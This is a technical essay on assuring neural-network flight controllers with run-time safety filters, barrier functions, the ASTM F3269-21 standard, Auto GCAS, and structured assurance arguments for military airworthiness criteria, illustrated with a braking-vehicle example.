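| 80 m | 40 m | +1 m/s² | +1 m/s² | +0.89 m/s² |

At 50 m, the blended output breaks the barrier condition for α = 1, yet the vehicle is still safe. When h is smooth, a short calculation shows why. The rate of change of h is linear in the command, so under the blend it is the same weighted average of the rates under the request and under the backup. The backup never reduces h in this example. If M is the fastest rate at which the request could reduce h, then h' ≥ -(1 - λ)M. Since 1 - e^(-βh) is never more than βh, this gives

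h' ≥ -βMh

This is the barrier condition with α = βM. At a speed of 20 m/s, a requested acceleration of 1 m/s² makes h fall at a rate of M = 24 m/s, so β = 0.1 per metre corresponds to α = 2.4 per second. A blended filter is therefore a barrier filter in which the engineer sets α indirectly, through β.

The blended filter, however, also changes safe requests. If the primary controller requests braking of 3 m/s² at 50 m, the ASIF leaves the request unchanged, but the blended filter increases the braking to about 3.7 m/s². Blending also requires that any mixture of two permitted commands be permitted. This holds for brakes and control surfaces with upper and lower limits, but not for a thruster that can only be on or off.

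Several limits are easier to combine in this design than in an ASIF. Singletary and colleagues take the smallest of the margins to the altitude limits and the geofence, a virtual boundary around the permitted area. Their backup manoeuvre is a level 180-degree turn. A state counts as safe only if this manoeuvre respects all the limits, so conflicting limits cannot leave the filter without a command, although they can make the safe set small.

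### What the filter still assumes about the primary controller

The blended filter guarantees safety only when the requested command meets certain conditions, although Hobbs and colleagues write that an assured filter does so whatever primary controller the engineer chooses. The theorem that Singletary and colleagues rely on requires the command to be locally Lipschitz in the state and piecewise continuous in time. Locally Lipschitz is slightly weaker than Lipschitz, because the fixed multiple may differ from one region of states to another. Piecewise continuous means the command may jump at isolated moments, for example when a pilot flicks a switch. The requested command must also be within the actuator limits, so if it might exceed them, the filter has to clip it first.

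A network that scores a list of manoeuvres and picks the highest score fails the condition because its command jumps at every state where two scores tie. The equation of motion may then have no solution in the ordinary sense, and the theorem does not apply. The theorem as written also does not cover a network with internal memory, because the network's command depends on past states as well as the present one.

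A digital computer can avoid this problem by holding each request constant until the next cycle. The request then does not depend on the state between updates, and it jumps only at isolated times. The theorem therefore applies to each interval in turn, even for a network that picks from a list. This argument requires the filter to keep adjusting the blend between updates. If the computer also holds the filter's output constant, the applicant needs a further proof that covers the time between cycles.

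A Simplex filter that works in discrete steps needs no such condition, because it tests each command it receives rather than the rule that produced it. But its proof covers only the end of each cycle, so the filter needs a buffer for the time in between. "Works with any controller" is therefore a fair engineering summary, but anyone writing an assurance argument should name the theorem it uses and show that the primary controller meets the theorem's condition.

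### The architecture in ASTM F3269-21

Manufacturers can build such a filter to an industry standard, ASTM International's F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). ASTM developed it for uncrewed aircraft but expects that it may also apply to parts of crewed aircraft and to ground systems. In the standard's design, four other components surround the primary controller, which ASTM calls the complex function.

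The input manager checks that sensor data are valid and consistent, and passes only reliable data to the other components. The safety monitor tracks the aircraft, the complex function or both, and selects which source should have control. The switch carries out that selection and sends exactly one command onwards. The recovery function is the backup controller, and a system may have several. This design is the Simplex architecture with an explicit input check.

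All four of these components must meet the design assurance level that a safety assessment sets, but the complex function need not. Nagarajan and colleagues, who describe a draft of the 2021 edition, explain that this is the level the complex function's job would otherwise demand. If a network does a job that requires level A, the most stringent level, every component that bounds it must reach level A. With the filter, engineers apply the same rigour to components they can analyse.

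ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021) separates the bounds that the aircraft must not cross from the thresholds at which the monitor acts. Crossing a bound counts as a failure of the whole run-time assurance system. In the braking example, the bound is the obstacle and the threshold is h = 0 plus an allowance for delay. At 20 m/s with a requested acceleration of +1 m/s², each tenth of a second of delay reduces the margin by about 2.4 m.

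The designer also has to define the system's coverage. Nagarajan and colleagues write that every point in the complex function's operating range needs a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe from that point. If either is missing, the designer has to add it or prohibit operation there. Control theorists would call the covered range an estimate of the safe set, but the working group set only high-level requirements and left implementation to the applicant. An applicant can use an invariance proof to justify the coverage, but can also follow the architecture without one.

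An ASIF fits this switching structure less naturally. Hobbs and colleagues say that the second edition could allow other kinds of filter. An applicant could present the barrier condition as the monitor and the quadratic program as the recovery function, but the solver would then have to meet the same assurance level as the rest of the filter. The network's request also enters the calculation directly, so an invalid number in it could corrupt the output. When Nagarajan and colleagues wrote, the working group was still debating whether to route the complex function's output through the input manager.

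Two of the standard's worked examples involve learning. The first is a machine-learning autopilot that improves its flying during operation. The run-time assurance system intervenes if the autopilot attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, and the pilot can also disengage it or take the controls. The second is an adaptive flight controller for an uncrewed aircraft, in which a neural network learns the difference between the design model and the real aircraft. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a version that uses a human safety pilot as the recovery function. The examples show that ASTM intended the architecture to cover controllers that learn online as well as frozen ones. They support an invariance argument less well, because nobody can prove that a set is invariant under a human pilot.

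The 2021 edition also widened the definition of a complex function. In 2017 the term meant software whose behaviour is hard to predict, but it now includes any hardware or software that has not gone through accepted aerospace assurance. A car component with a long service history can therefore qualify. ASTM says this edition lets manufacturers upgrade the complex function after certification with few further changes to the approval, which would suit a network that engineers retrain regularly. ASTM's catalogue lists F3269-21 as active and last updated in November 2021.

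### Auto GCAS as a precedent

The best-known filter of this kind in service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on US fighter aircraft. It also helped inspire ASTM standard F3269-17. In *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, Hook and Skoog describe how NASA extended its work on ground collisions to other hazards, and how ASTM then set up a working group to turn the resulting architecture into a standard.

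Auto GCAS is a Simplex filter with a human pilot as the primary controller. It uses GPS and a digital terrain map to predict the path of an escape manoeuvre, which on the F-16 is a roll to wings level followed by a 5g pull-up. When the predicted path meets the terrain plus a buffer, the system flies the manoeuvre and holds control until the aircraft is clear. Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 flight in which a student F-16 pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds before Auto GCAS recovered it, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

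The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits Auto GCAS with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. The figure is undated, but it is higher than the nine lives Hook and Skoog reported earlier. By 2016 more than 600 F-16s had the software, according to the U.S. Air Force, and the F-35 followed in 2019. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the U.S. Navy is about to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers.

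Saves show that the system works in real emergencies, but they do not give a failure rate because the count omits the times the system should have acted and did not. The test record is more useful for estimating that rate. The Air Force reports 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 test flights without a failure. If the recoveries were independent and typical of service, the same reasoning as for failure-free flight hours gives 95% confidence that fewer than about one in 560 would fail. AFRL also states that ground collisions cause 75% of F-16 fatalities and that the system can prevent 98% of these.

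These figures are excellent for a system that adds protection to an aircraft the pilot could already fly. If Auto GCAS fails to act, the pilot is no worse off than without it. But when a filter replaces verification of a neural network, the case for the network's safety depends on the filter. Preventing 98% of collisions would be inadequate if the network regularly requested commands that would cause them.

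The designers of Auto GCAS also had different priorities. Hobbs and colleagues list its requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. They report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. The system does not start a recovery during landing or aerial refuelling, or if a subsystem it depends on has failed. The pilot can interrupt a recovery or turn the system off. These limits are sensible with a trained pilot in the cockpit, but if the filter around an unverified network switched itself off, nothing verified would be in control. Such a filter has to keep working after a fault or hand over control to something else that is safe.

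Even the timing of Auto GCAS's automatic recovery depends on having a pilot. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and started a recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. From the results, the designers judged that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, since an alert pilot would already have acted. Auto GCAS therefore rarely activates, whereas a network trained for performance may fly close to its limits for long periods and trigger its filter far more often. The record of Auto GCAS is good evidence that a simple monitor and a fixed manoeuvre can work on a fleet of fast aircraft, but it is little evidence of how a filter performs when triggered so often.

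## Writing the proof as an assurance argument

Standards and guidelines mostly specify only the evidence an applicant must produce. In 2015, Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, identified this as their main difference from assurance cases, which also include an explicit argument from the evidence to the claim. That argument matters more when a system uses a filter, because the evidence no longer concerns the component that flies the aircraft. Rowanhill and colleagues wrote such an argument for an aircraft whose neural network sends its commands through an active set invariance filter (ASIF).

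### How a filter changes the inference

Let V_p stand for the safety properties the aircraft must have, such as staying inside a geofence. Without a filter, Rowanhill and colleagues write the reasoning as

C_v ∧ V_v ∴_I V_p

Here C_v is the set of controller properties that engineers verify, and V_v is the set of vehicle properties. The symbol ∧ means "and", and ∴_I means "therefore, by inductive reasoning". With a filter, the reasoning becomes

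C'_v ∧ R_v ∧ V'_v ∴_I V_p

where R_v is a set of filter properties and the primes mark the simpler sets that remain for the controller and the vehicle. In the braking example, C_v would have to include the property that the network brakes in time from every state it might reach. C'_v needs only the property that the network sends a valid number, plus any condition that the theorem places on its control law.

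V'_v can be simpler than V_v and still include items that V_v lacks. An invariance proof needs explicit limits on disturbances, delays and tracking error, which might never have been stated in a conventional test programme.

Both formulas use inductive reasoning, although the second relies partly on a theorem. In an inductive inference, the premises make the conclusion likely but new evidence could still refute it, whereas the conclusion of a deductive inference must be true if the premises are. Graydon (2015), in *Formal Assurance Arguments*, gives a typical inductive example: engineers identified hazards adequately and manage every hazard they identified, so they manage all hazards. An accident from an unidentified hazard would refute this conclusion. Changing the first premise to "engineers identified all hazards" makes the inference deductive, but the engineers still have to reach the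 new premise by induction. An invariance proof likewise makes the step from the barrier condition to the safe set deductive, and moves the doubt to whether the model describes the vehicle.

### Goal Structuring Notation

Rowanhill and colleagues present their argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a way of drawing assurance arguments as diagrams. According to *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2020), the nuclear industry began writing safety cases in the 1950s, and researchers at the University of York and the company Adelard laid the conceptual basis for structured arguments in the 1990s. GSN dates from the 1990s work.

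A GSN diagram starts with the main claim in a rectangle at the top. Below it, a parallelogram holds the strategy, which explains how smaller claims together support the main one. Each smaller claim has its own rectangle and either divides again or ends in a circle that names a piece of evidence. Context elements state the conditions under which a claim applies, such as the type of road or the range of speeds. GSN's rules govern which elements may connect but, as Graydon notes, not the text inside them, so a correctly drawn diagram can still contain a bad argument.

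### The argument from the top claim down

The top claim is that the network and filter together are safe even when the network requests an unsafe command. By "safe", Rowanhill and colleagues mean that the filter sends a functionally safe control signal. Such a signal, "if performed and correctly actuated by the plant" (the vehicle), keeps the vehicle within its safety constraints now and for as long as this controller remains in charge without interruption.

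This definition describes a command rather than the vehicle's behaviour, so it does not cover a jammed control surface or a pilot who takes over for a minute and hands back the aircraft in an unsafe state. The step from the top claim to V_p is therefore inductive, and the applicant needs separate evidence that the actuators work and that the vehicle is in the safe set whenever the controller takes over.

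Engineers gather some of the support directly, by simulating the whole system in representative scenarios and edge cases to check that it behaves as intended. Rowanhill and colleagues accept that this ordinary inductive evidence is not enough by itself.

Most of the support for the argument comes from the theory of the filter. The argument rests on two claims: all the network's commands pass through the filter, and the filter outputs only commands that satisfy the constraints. If both are true, we can deduce that no unsafe command from the network reaches the vehicle. The evidence that all commands pass through the filter is inductive, because it depends on engineers inspecting the design and missing nothing. The architecture also contains a command component that sets the operating modes of the network and the filter, so the inspection has to cover every mode, including any that switches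 the filter off.

To show that the filter sends only acceptable commands, the applicant argues that a timely and reliable algorithm exists and that engineers can implement it effectively. The evidence for the algorithm is published proofs and the fact that finding the nearest safe command is a quadratic program. The proofs are deductive, but engineers determine inductively, by analysis and measurement, whether the algorithm finishes in time on a particular flight computer.

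Rowanhill and colleagues call the central mathematical step the "core induction property". If the present state satisfies the barrier functions, the filter can satisfy them again at the next iteration. The name is confusing because mathematical induction is a form of deduction. If a property holds at the start and every step preserves it, it holds at every step. But the theorem cannot show that the vehicle started in the safe set, so this needs separate evidence.

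The mathematical step requires barrier functions that are correct and compatible, meaning that the filter can satisfy them all at once. Mathematical analysis can prove that they are compatible in the model. Showing that they are correct takes the largest part of the argument, which Rowanhill and colleagues found too big to print as a figure. The applicant has to show deductively that the derivation is sound, and non-deductively that the safety constraint is the right one, that the models of the vehicle and its environment are good enough, and that the vehicle responds as expected in normal and disturbed conditions.

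Finally, the applicant has to show, again by inductive argument, that hardware and software faults do not defeat the design. Rowanhill and colleagues support this with an architecture specification and explicit safety requirements, but leave the detailed argument out of their paper because the handbook's standard methods apply. Their published argument therefore covers what is new about the filter, and an applicant still has to supply the usual evidence for the computer that runs it.

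### A small argument for the braking vehicle

The same structure works for the vehicle approaching an obstacle. The top claim is that the vehicle does not hit the obstacle while the filter is active. The context is a straight, level road, a fixed obstacle and a braking deceleration of a = 5 m/s². The strategy is to apply the barrier theorem to h = d - v²/(2a) and show that the theorem's premises hold for this vehicle.

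| Sub-claim | Evidence needed | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. In the model, the barrier condition keeps h at or above zero | The proof, checked by an independent reviewer | Deductive |
| 2. Every state with h ≥ 0 has a permitted command that satisfies the condition | The calculation that the condition never requires braking harder than a | Deductive |
| 3. The vehicle has h ≥ 0 when the filter takes charge | Tests of a start-up check that keeps the brakes on otherwise | Inductive |
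| 4. Every command to the brakes and motor comes from the filter | Inspection of the wiring and software in every operating mode | Inductive |
| 5. The software computes the condition correctly and on time | Proof of the code; timing measurements on the vehicle's computer | Deductive for the code, inductive for the timing |
| 6. The measured distance and speed are accurate enough | Tests of the sensors against reference instruments | Inductive |
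| 7. The vehicle follows its commands, including full braking at 5 m/s² | Brake tests with worn pads, a full load and the worst permitted road surface | Inductive |

If all seven sub-claims are true, then d = h + v²/(2a) ≥ h ≥ 0, so the vehicle does not hit the obstacle. But one false sub-claim breaks the argument, even though the proof is still correct. Suppose the brakes deliver only 4.5 m/s² instead of the 5 m/s² the proof assumes. A vehicle that starts full braking on the boundary of the safe set at 20 m/s then needs 44.4 m to stop instead of 40 m, and hits the obstacle at about 6.3 m/s.

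### How much of the argument should be formal

Some researchers want to turn the assurance argument itself into a proof that a computer can check. Graydon surveyed twenty papers that propose formalising such arguments, including two by Rushby from 2010 and 2013. Rushby suggested translating as much of a safety argument as possible into symbolic logic, so that experts could focus on the parts that need judgement. A reviewer could also delete an assumption and see where the proof fails. In support, he reported that theorem provers had found subtle flaws in his own verification work.

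Graydon found no substantial evidence in any of the twenty papers that formalising arguments is beneficial. His main objection is that a computer checks the form of an argument but not its meaning. In his example, a short program takes the premises that Desert Bank is a bank and that banks are next to rivers, and concludes that Desert Bank is next to a river. An invariance argument can go wrong in the same way if "safe" means "h ≥ 0" in the proof but "unlikely to hurt anyone" in the top claim.

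Graydon also looked at the mistakes people make in practice. An earlier review by Greenwell and colleagues had found 45 fallacies in three safety arguments. Sixteen involved using the wrong reasons for a claim, and ten involved ambiguous language. None was strictly formal, meaning detectable from the symbols alone. A proof checker would accept the rule "if reviewers have read the code and the unit tests pass, the software meets its deadlines", although the conclusion does not follow. Formal logic also means fewer people can read the argument, and managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors all need to read it.

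Human reviewers are also unreliable. Greenwell's two reviewers each missed fallacies that the other found, but those were informal fallacies, which a proof checker would also miss, so this is a weak defence of machine-checked arguments. Rushby called his proposals speculative and asked others to test them, and Graydon credits him as the only author in the survey to admit that the benefit was still a hypothesis. Nemouchi, Foster and colleagues (2019) continued to work on machine-checked assurance cases while acknowledging that such cases are mainly for people to read.

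The argument for the filter is in English and cites the proof as evidence, so these objections hardly affect it. Graydon treats this use of proofs as normal practice and excluded papers about individual proofs from his survey. In Assurance 2.0, the method Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) discuss in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, engineers also do complex logical work, such as verifying an algorithm, outside the argument and cite the result as evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby also quote the computer scientist Cliff Jones, who warned that mathematics can show that a program meets its specification but not that the specification does anything useful.

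The remaining disagreement is about the steps between the claims. *CoDefeater* (2024) describes inductive steps as typical of assurance arguments, but Bloomfield and Rushby want every step to be deductive. They argue that if the smaller claims only suggest the larger one, either the step is wrong or a claim is missing. They write the missing condition as a side-claim. For the braking vehicle, the step from "the model stays in the set" to "the vehicle stays in the set" needs a side-claim that the model covers every way the vehicle can move in the stated context.

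Graydon's point about relocating the induction applies here, since somebody still has to believe the side-claim. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that both their premises and their conclusion are plausible rather than certain. The benefit is that the doubtful step is now written down, so a reviewer can challenge it. This style suits an invariance argument particularly well, because the theorem already lists most of the conditions it needs.

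### How much the evidence is worth

Tests alone cannot establish most of the sub-claims in the braking example. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore distinguish between measured claims and useful ones. "The vehicle stopped within 40 m from 20 m/s in 200 trials" is a measured claim. The useful claim is "The brakes will always deliver 5 m/s²", and inferring it from the trials requires a reason to think that they included the worst conditions.

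An American study of damaged aircraft in the Second World War found that returning aircraft had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. The fuselage seemed to need armour most, but the sample included only aircraft that had survived. The statistician Abraham Wald concluded that aircraft hit in the engines were not coming back, so the engines needed the armour.

To measure the value of evidence E for a claim C, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest comparing how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false:

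log [P(E|C) / P(E|¬C)]

By this measure, some simulations of the filter provide very little evidence. Suppose engineers simulate the vehicle with the same model they used in the proof, and the simulated vehicle never hits the obstacle. They would get this result whether or not the real brakes deliver 5 m/s², so the two probabilities are equal, the logarithm of their ratio is zero, and the simulation doesn't support the claim about the brakes. If a track test has a 99% chance of success with good brakes and a 10% chance with weak ones, passing it gives a measure of about 1 in base 10, which multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by nearly ten. Rowanhill and colleagues ask for simulation at higher fidelity than the design model, with checks that the simulation is valid, which is more useful than running the design model again.

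The method does not establish how much evidence is enough for an authority. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) points out that Assurance 2.0 leaves practitioners to choose their own thresholds. Combining confidence in the sub-claims into a single figure can also mislead. If a reviewer is 99% confident in each of the seven sub-claims, multiplying the values gives about 93% for the top claim. The more cautious rule from Bloomfield and Rushby, which adds up the doubts, also gives 93%. Deleting a sub-claim leaves a gap in the argument but raises the product to 94%. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that the absolute numbers mean little and recommend them only for comparing arguments. Graydon and Holloway tested twelve other ways of calculating confidence and found that all of them could produce implausible results. The 93% is also not a failure rate, so an authority could not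 compare it with 10^-9 per hour.

Confidence from an argument may still reduce the amount of testing. Bloomfield and Rushby say that if an observer is already 95% confident that a system has no critical faults, n failure-free hours make another 10n likely. An authority could also first consider only the first few months of a small fleet's operation, then add operating experience as it accumulates. On that basis, they suggest that 10^4 hours of testing might be adequate.

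This is the best answer so far to the testing problem, but it depends on the 95% being justified. Bloomfield and Rushby write mainly about traditional systems that their designers understand almost completely. Nobody understands a large network that well, so in an invariance argument the confidence would have to come from understanding the filter and the vehicle.

### Recording reasons for doubt

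People who argue for a conclusion tend to look for evidence that supports it. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson has criticised safety cases partly because of this confirmation bias. Habli and colleagues, who work on safety cases themselves, consider this criticism credible, though they reject others, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. The criticism clearly applies to a company that needs certification to sell its aircraft.

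The usual response is to record the reasons for doubt, called defeaters. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, such as a permitted road surface on which the brakes deliver only 4 m/s². An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as every brake test having used new pads. An undercutting defeater identifies a flaw in the reasoning, so the conclusion might be false even if the premises are true.

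The small argument above contains a flaw of this last kind. The theorem assumes that the command satisfies the barrier condition at every instant, but the computer holds each command for a tenth of a second. When the vehicle is stationary, the barrier condition does not depend on the command, so the filter passes a request to accelerate at 1 m/s² however close the obstacle is. A tenth of a second later, the vehicle has moved 5 mm and needs another 1 mm to stop, so h has fallen by 6 mm. If the vehicle started with less than 6 mm of margin, it has left the safe set.

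If the vehicle cannot accelerate faster than 1 m/s², the engineer can fix this by adding a 6 mm buffer to the condition and making the filter brake fully inside the buffer. A vehicle that can accelerate at 5 m/s² needs a 5 cm buffer. These distances hardly matter on a road, but without the buffer, all seven sub-claims could be true while the top claim was false.

In Assurance 2.0, a defeater that nobody has investigated, or that turns out to be right, leaves the claim it challenges unsupported. It does not usually make the claim false, since the vehicle may be safe for some other reason. The applicant can change the design or the argument, show that the defeater is wrong, or accept it as a residual doubt if the risk is small enough. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that small risks accumulate. For example, a code analysis that leaves ten questions for human reviewers to settle might be acceptable,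 but one that leaves a hundred might not. They keep resolved defeaters in the record so that an assessor with the same worry can see how the applicant dealt with it.

Some researchers measure confidence by counting how many defeaters the applicant has resolved. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) notes that confidence should rise with each defeater resolved, but that nobody has defined by how much. Counting also scores a team that has resolved 99 of 100 trivial defeaters above one that has resolved 9 of 10 serious ones.

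Recording doubts helps only if somebody looks for them seriously. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) recommends building a counter-case, which here would mean trying to prove that the vehicle can hit the obstacle. The people who wrote the original argument are poorly placed to do this, so an authority would do better to give the task to an independent team. Rowanhill and colleagues say that technical and regulatory experts must always vet the arguments, though they do not discuss defeaters. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that using defeaters systematically is new and that the best way to do it needs further evaluation.

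### Whether such arguments improve decisions

In 2020, there was little evidence that writing safety cases makes systems safer. Habli and colleagues found almost no serious research on whether the effort would be better spent on other safety work. The main study of effectiveness relied on interviews with practitioners and on published literature, which contained few systematic experiments. Reports of large projects that had used safety cases successfully were little more than detailed anecdotes. Some critics would prefer strict standards that tell engineers exactly what to do for each type of system.

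Habli and colleagues reply that nobody has measured the effectiveness of most other safety activities either. Companies rarely publish their safety cases, and no manager will pay to develop the same aircraft twice, once with a safety case and once without. They think researchers should compare safety cases with the alternatives and find out when and how each works. They also suggest that writing the argument may help engineers understand their system better, in which case generating it automatically could remove some of the benefit.

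The case for using a written argument instead of a strict standard is stronger for a learned controller behind a filter than for a conventional autopilot. A strict standard works when experts already agree on what evidence is sufficient, but MIL-HDBK-516C was not written for ASIFs. Until a standard covers them, an authority has to decide case by case whether a proof, a set of brake tests and an inspection of the wiring are enough. With a written argument, other experts can at least check how the authority reached its decision.

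## Using the argument to show compliance with airworthiness criteria

Rowanhill and colleagues wrote their argument to show compliance with the MIL-HDBK-516C criteria that a neural network cannot meet by the usual methods. The handbook allows this in principle, since each programme agrees its own criteria and methods with the airworthiness authority. An applicant still has to work out which criteria need an argument, how much of each criterion the argument satisfies, and what evidence to collect.

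The Department of Defense issued revision C of the handbook in December 2014, and according to Rowanhill and colleagues, the committee behind it did not anticipate active set invariance filters. In 2022, the US Air Force's airworthiness office issued an advisory to programme offices, *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality*, about neural networks and other algorithms that learn or adapt, which it calls "complex functions". The office warned that these typically do not meet all the verification expectations in Section 15 of the handbook, which covers computer systems and software. Programmes that use them for safety-critical work may therefore need particular architectures and a tailored set of standards and methods of compliance.

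Rowanhill and colleagues propose an example of each, with the filter as the architecture and the argument as the tailored method. The Air Force office mentioned neither filters nor assurance arguments, so its advice is compatible with the proposal but does not endorse it.

### Screening Sections 14 and 15

The first step was to describe the controller as a system processing architecture, the handbook's term for an account of the processing components, what each one does and how signals pass between them. The components here are the network, the filter, a command component that sets the operating modes, and a recorder. Rowanhill and colleagues then traced each function through the chain of components that carries it out and linked it to the hazards it could cause. They judged every chain safety-critical except the one for the recorder's monitoring.

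The network is therefore still part of the safety-critical software, even with a filter after it. ASTM F3269-21 differs in emphasis, as it exempts the primary controller from the required assurance level. An applicant who relies on both documents should expect the authority to ask how much assurance the network needs.

Rowanhill and colleagues next examined the criteria that bear on autonomous control in Section 14, on system safety, and Section 15. For each criterion, they asked whether the handbook's own method of compliance was sufficient and practicable. If it was, they kept it. If a complex or online-learning network could not easily satisfy the criterion that way, they considered an argument instead. Only criteria 14.3.3 and 15.2.3 needed one.

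It is plausible that only two criteria need the argument. A typical frozen network does the same arithmetic in every cycle, so engineers can measure its running time and memory use much as they would for other software. The special difficulty is showing how its commands affect the aircraft. Limiting the argument to that question also means the authority doesn't have to review an unfamiliar kind of evidence where a familiar one would do.

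The result depends on a judgement of what is practicable. The paper does not give the number of criteria screened or explain why each of the others passed, and the Air Force's warning about Section 15 lists no individual criteria against which to check the result. An applicant should repeat the screening for the actual network and aircraft.

### Partial compliance with criterion 14.3.3

Criterion 14.3.3 requires engineers to evaluate the software to eliminate its contribution to hazardous events. They can examine a conventional controller's control function over its whole range, but Rowanhill and colleagues consider this impractical for a complex network. Their argument shows instead that the network and filter together work correctly and that the filter's constraints exclude certain hazardous states. The control function therefore cannot steer the aircraft into those states. The argument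 does not cover other hazards, so Rowanhill and colleagues claim only partial compliance.

Suppose the filter on an uncrewed aircraft enforces a geofence and a minimum altitude. The argument then covers leaving the permitted area and descending into flat ground, but not hitting another aircraft inside the area or turning hard enough to overstress the wing. The engineer would have to add constraints on separation and load, or address those hazards another way. Other hazards are easy to overlook because they develop slowly. For example, if the network keeps steering toward the geofence and the filter keeps turning the aircraft back, the aircraft can satisfy both constraints until it runs out of fuel.

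Adding constraints extends the coverage, but the filter must be able to satisfy all of them at once, and each new constraint can shrink the safe set and make the filter intervene more often.

Partial compliance need not prevent certification, because an applicant can combine several methods under one criterion. The authority would need a list that matches every hazard to the method that addresses it. Otherwise, a strong proof about the geofence could distract from hazards that no method covers.

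### Finding the hazards

The invariance proof cannot produce the list of hazards, because it starts from constraints that somebody has already chosen. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (Hobbs, Heiner, Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2022) looks for the hazards separately.

Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when no component breaks. Analysts start with the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then diagram which parts of the system command which others and what feedback each receives. For every command, they ask when it would be dangerous to omit it, give it, give it at the wrong time, or stop it too soon or too late. Finally, they look for scenarios that could lead to each unsafe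 command and write requirements to prevent them.

For the filter on the braking vehicle, this would produce at least four entries:

- The filter does not brake when the margin h reaches zero.
- The filter brakes fully with another car close behind.
- The filter starts braking a tenth of a second late.
- The filter releases the brakes while the vehicle is still moving towards the obstacle.

The barrier proof rules out a failure to brake at h = 0, provided its premises hold, but it does not cover a collision with the car behind. An engineer who relied on the proof alone might miss this hazard, because the filter would be working as designed.

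Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues describe their study as the first use of STPA on a neural network controller bounded by run-time assurance. The study includes a control diagram for flight-testing such a controller on a full-scale aircraft. The signal numbers in the architecture of Rowanhill and colleagues refer to a diagram from this analysis. The analysis produced hazards, unsafe commands, scenarios and safety requirements, which the team then used in its assurance case.

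They suggest extending the analysis to more wingman aircraft and a wider range of operating conditions, so an applicant with a larger formation cannot reuse the list unchanged. STPA also cannot prove that a list of hazards is complete, so full coverage under 14.3.3 would still depend on inductive reasoning.

### Criterion 15.2.3 and the claim of no limitation

Criterion 15.2.3, on integration methodology, requires a plan for verifying all the functions of the processing architecture, including their functional requirements. Complete verification of the network's control function is again impractical, but one of its main requirements is to keep the vehicle within a specified set of safety constraints at all times. Rowanhill and colleagues point out that engineers can test the reasoning behind the filter incrementally, so the plan can verify this requirement through the filter. They list no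 limitations for this criterion.

The contrast with 14.3.3 arises because that criterion concerns hazards, which exist whether or not the designers have thought of them, while 15.2.3 concerns requirements that the designers have written down. If the designers of the braking vehicle forget the car behind, they can still verify every requirement in their specification. A vehicle can therefore comply fully with 15.2.3 and still be unsafe, so an authority should not treat that compliance as making up for the gaps under 14.3.3.

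Even so, "None" understates the limitations. A control function usually has requirements besides safety, such as reaching a waypoint on time or holding a position in formation. The engineer might turn the formation requirement into another constraint, but an invariance proof cannot show that the aircraft will reach the waypoint. If the specification includes such requirements, the plan has to verify them by other means, such as tests of the network. The entry is defensible if it refers only to the safety constraints. The screening also covered online-learning networks, for which "None" is a stronger claim that needs its own examination.

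### Turning the argument into a list of evidence

Rowanhill and colleagues derived a method of compliance from the argument by collecting the evidence at the bottom of each branch. The part of the list they published as an example covers the claim that the barrier functions are correct. The table gives seven of its entries, with an illustration for the braking vehicle.

| Claim | Evidence to collect | Example for the braking vehicle |
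|---|---|---|
| The safety constraint is correct | Specification, peer review, sign-off by the authority | Agreement that the rule is d ≥ 0 and not, say, a gap of 2 m |
| The model of the vehicle's motion is sufficient | Model analysis and review, higher-fidelity simulation with validity checks | A simulation that includes tyre grip |
| The model of disturbances is sufficient | Table of limits, review of standards and literature, expert review | Wind and slope change the acceleration by at most 1 m/s² |
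| Control states, rates and delays are known | Documentation | The delay between a command and brake pressure |
| The barrier function follows from the constraint | Mathematical derivation, peer and expert review | The derivation of h = d - v²/(2a) |
| Tracking error is acceptable | Simulation results and checks of their validity | The difference between requested and actual braking |
| Control is correct in off-nominal conditions | Model analysis, expert review of the conditions, plots of the vehicle's response | Stops with worn pads on a wet road |

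The authority's sign-off on the constraint is the most useful item here because it settles what "safe" means before anyone spends money on the proof. An applicant who waits until the end for sign-off could have a valid proof of the wrong property. Agreeing the constraint first also fits the Air Force's recommendation that programmes consult its specialists early about learned functions.

The evidence for delays is weaker, although even a short delay reduces the safety margin. Documentation records what the designers believe the delay to be, so an authority would reasonably want measurements as well.

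Rowanhill and colleagues also count the evidence for their arguments as a whole. They report 51 pieces in the text, but the entries in their breakdown add up to 55.

| Type of evidence | Count |
|---|---|
| Proofs, equations and mathematical analysis | 11 |
| Analysis of requirements, assumptions and guarantees | 8 |
| Analysis of simulation inputs | 8 |
| Peer and expert review | 6 |
| Simulation results | 5 |
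| Static analyses | 3 |
| Documentation | 3 |
| Analyses of whether models are sufficient | 3 |
| Tool validation | 2 |
| Numerical and discrete-time stability analyses | 2 |
| STPA tables | 1 |
| Analysis of computational cost | 1 |
| Performance analysis and testing | 1 |
| Goals left to the implementer | 1 |
| Total of the entries | 55 |

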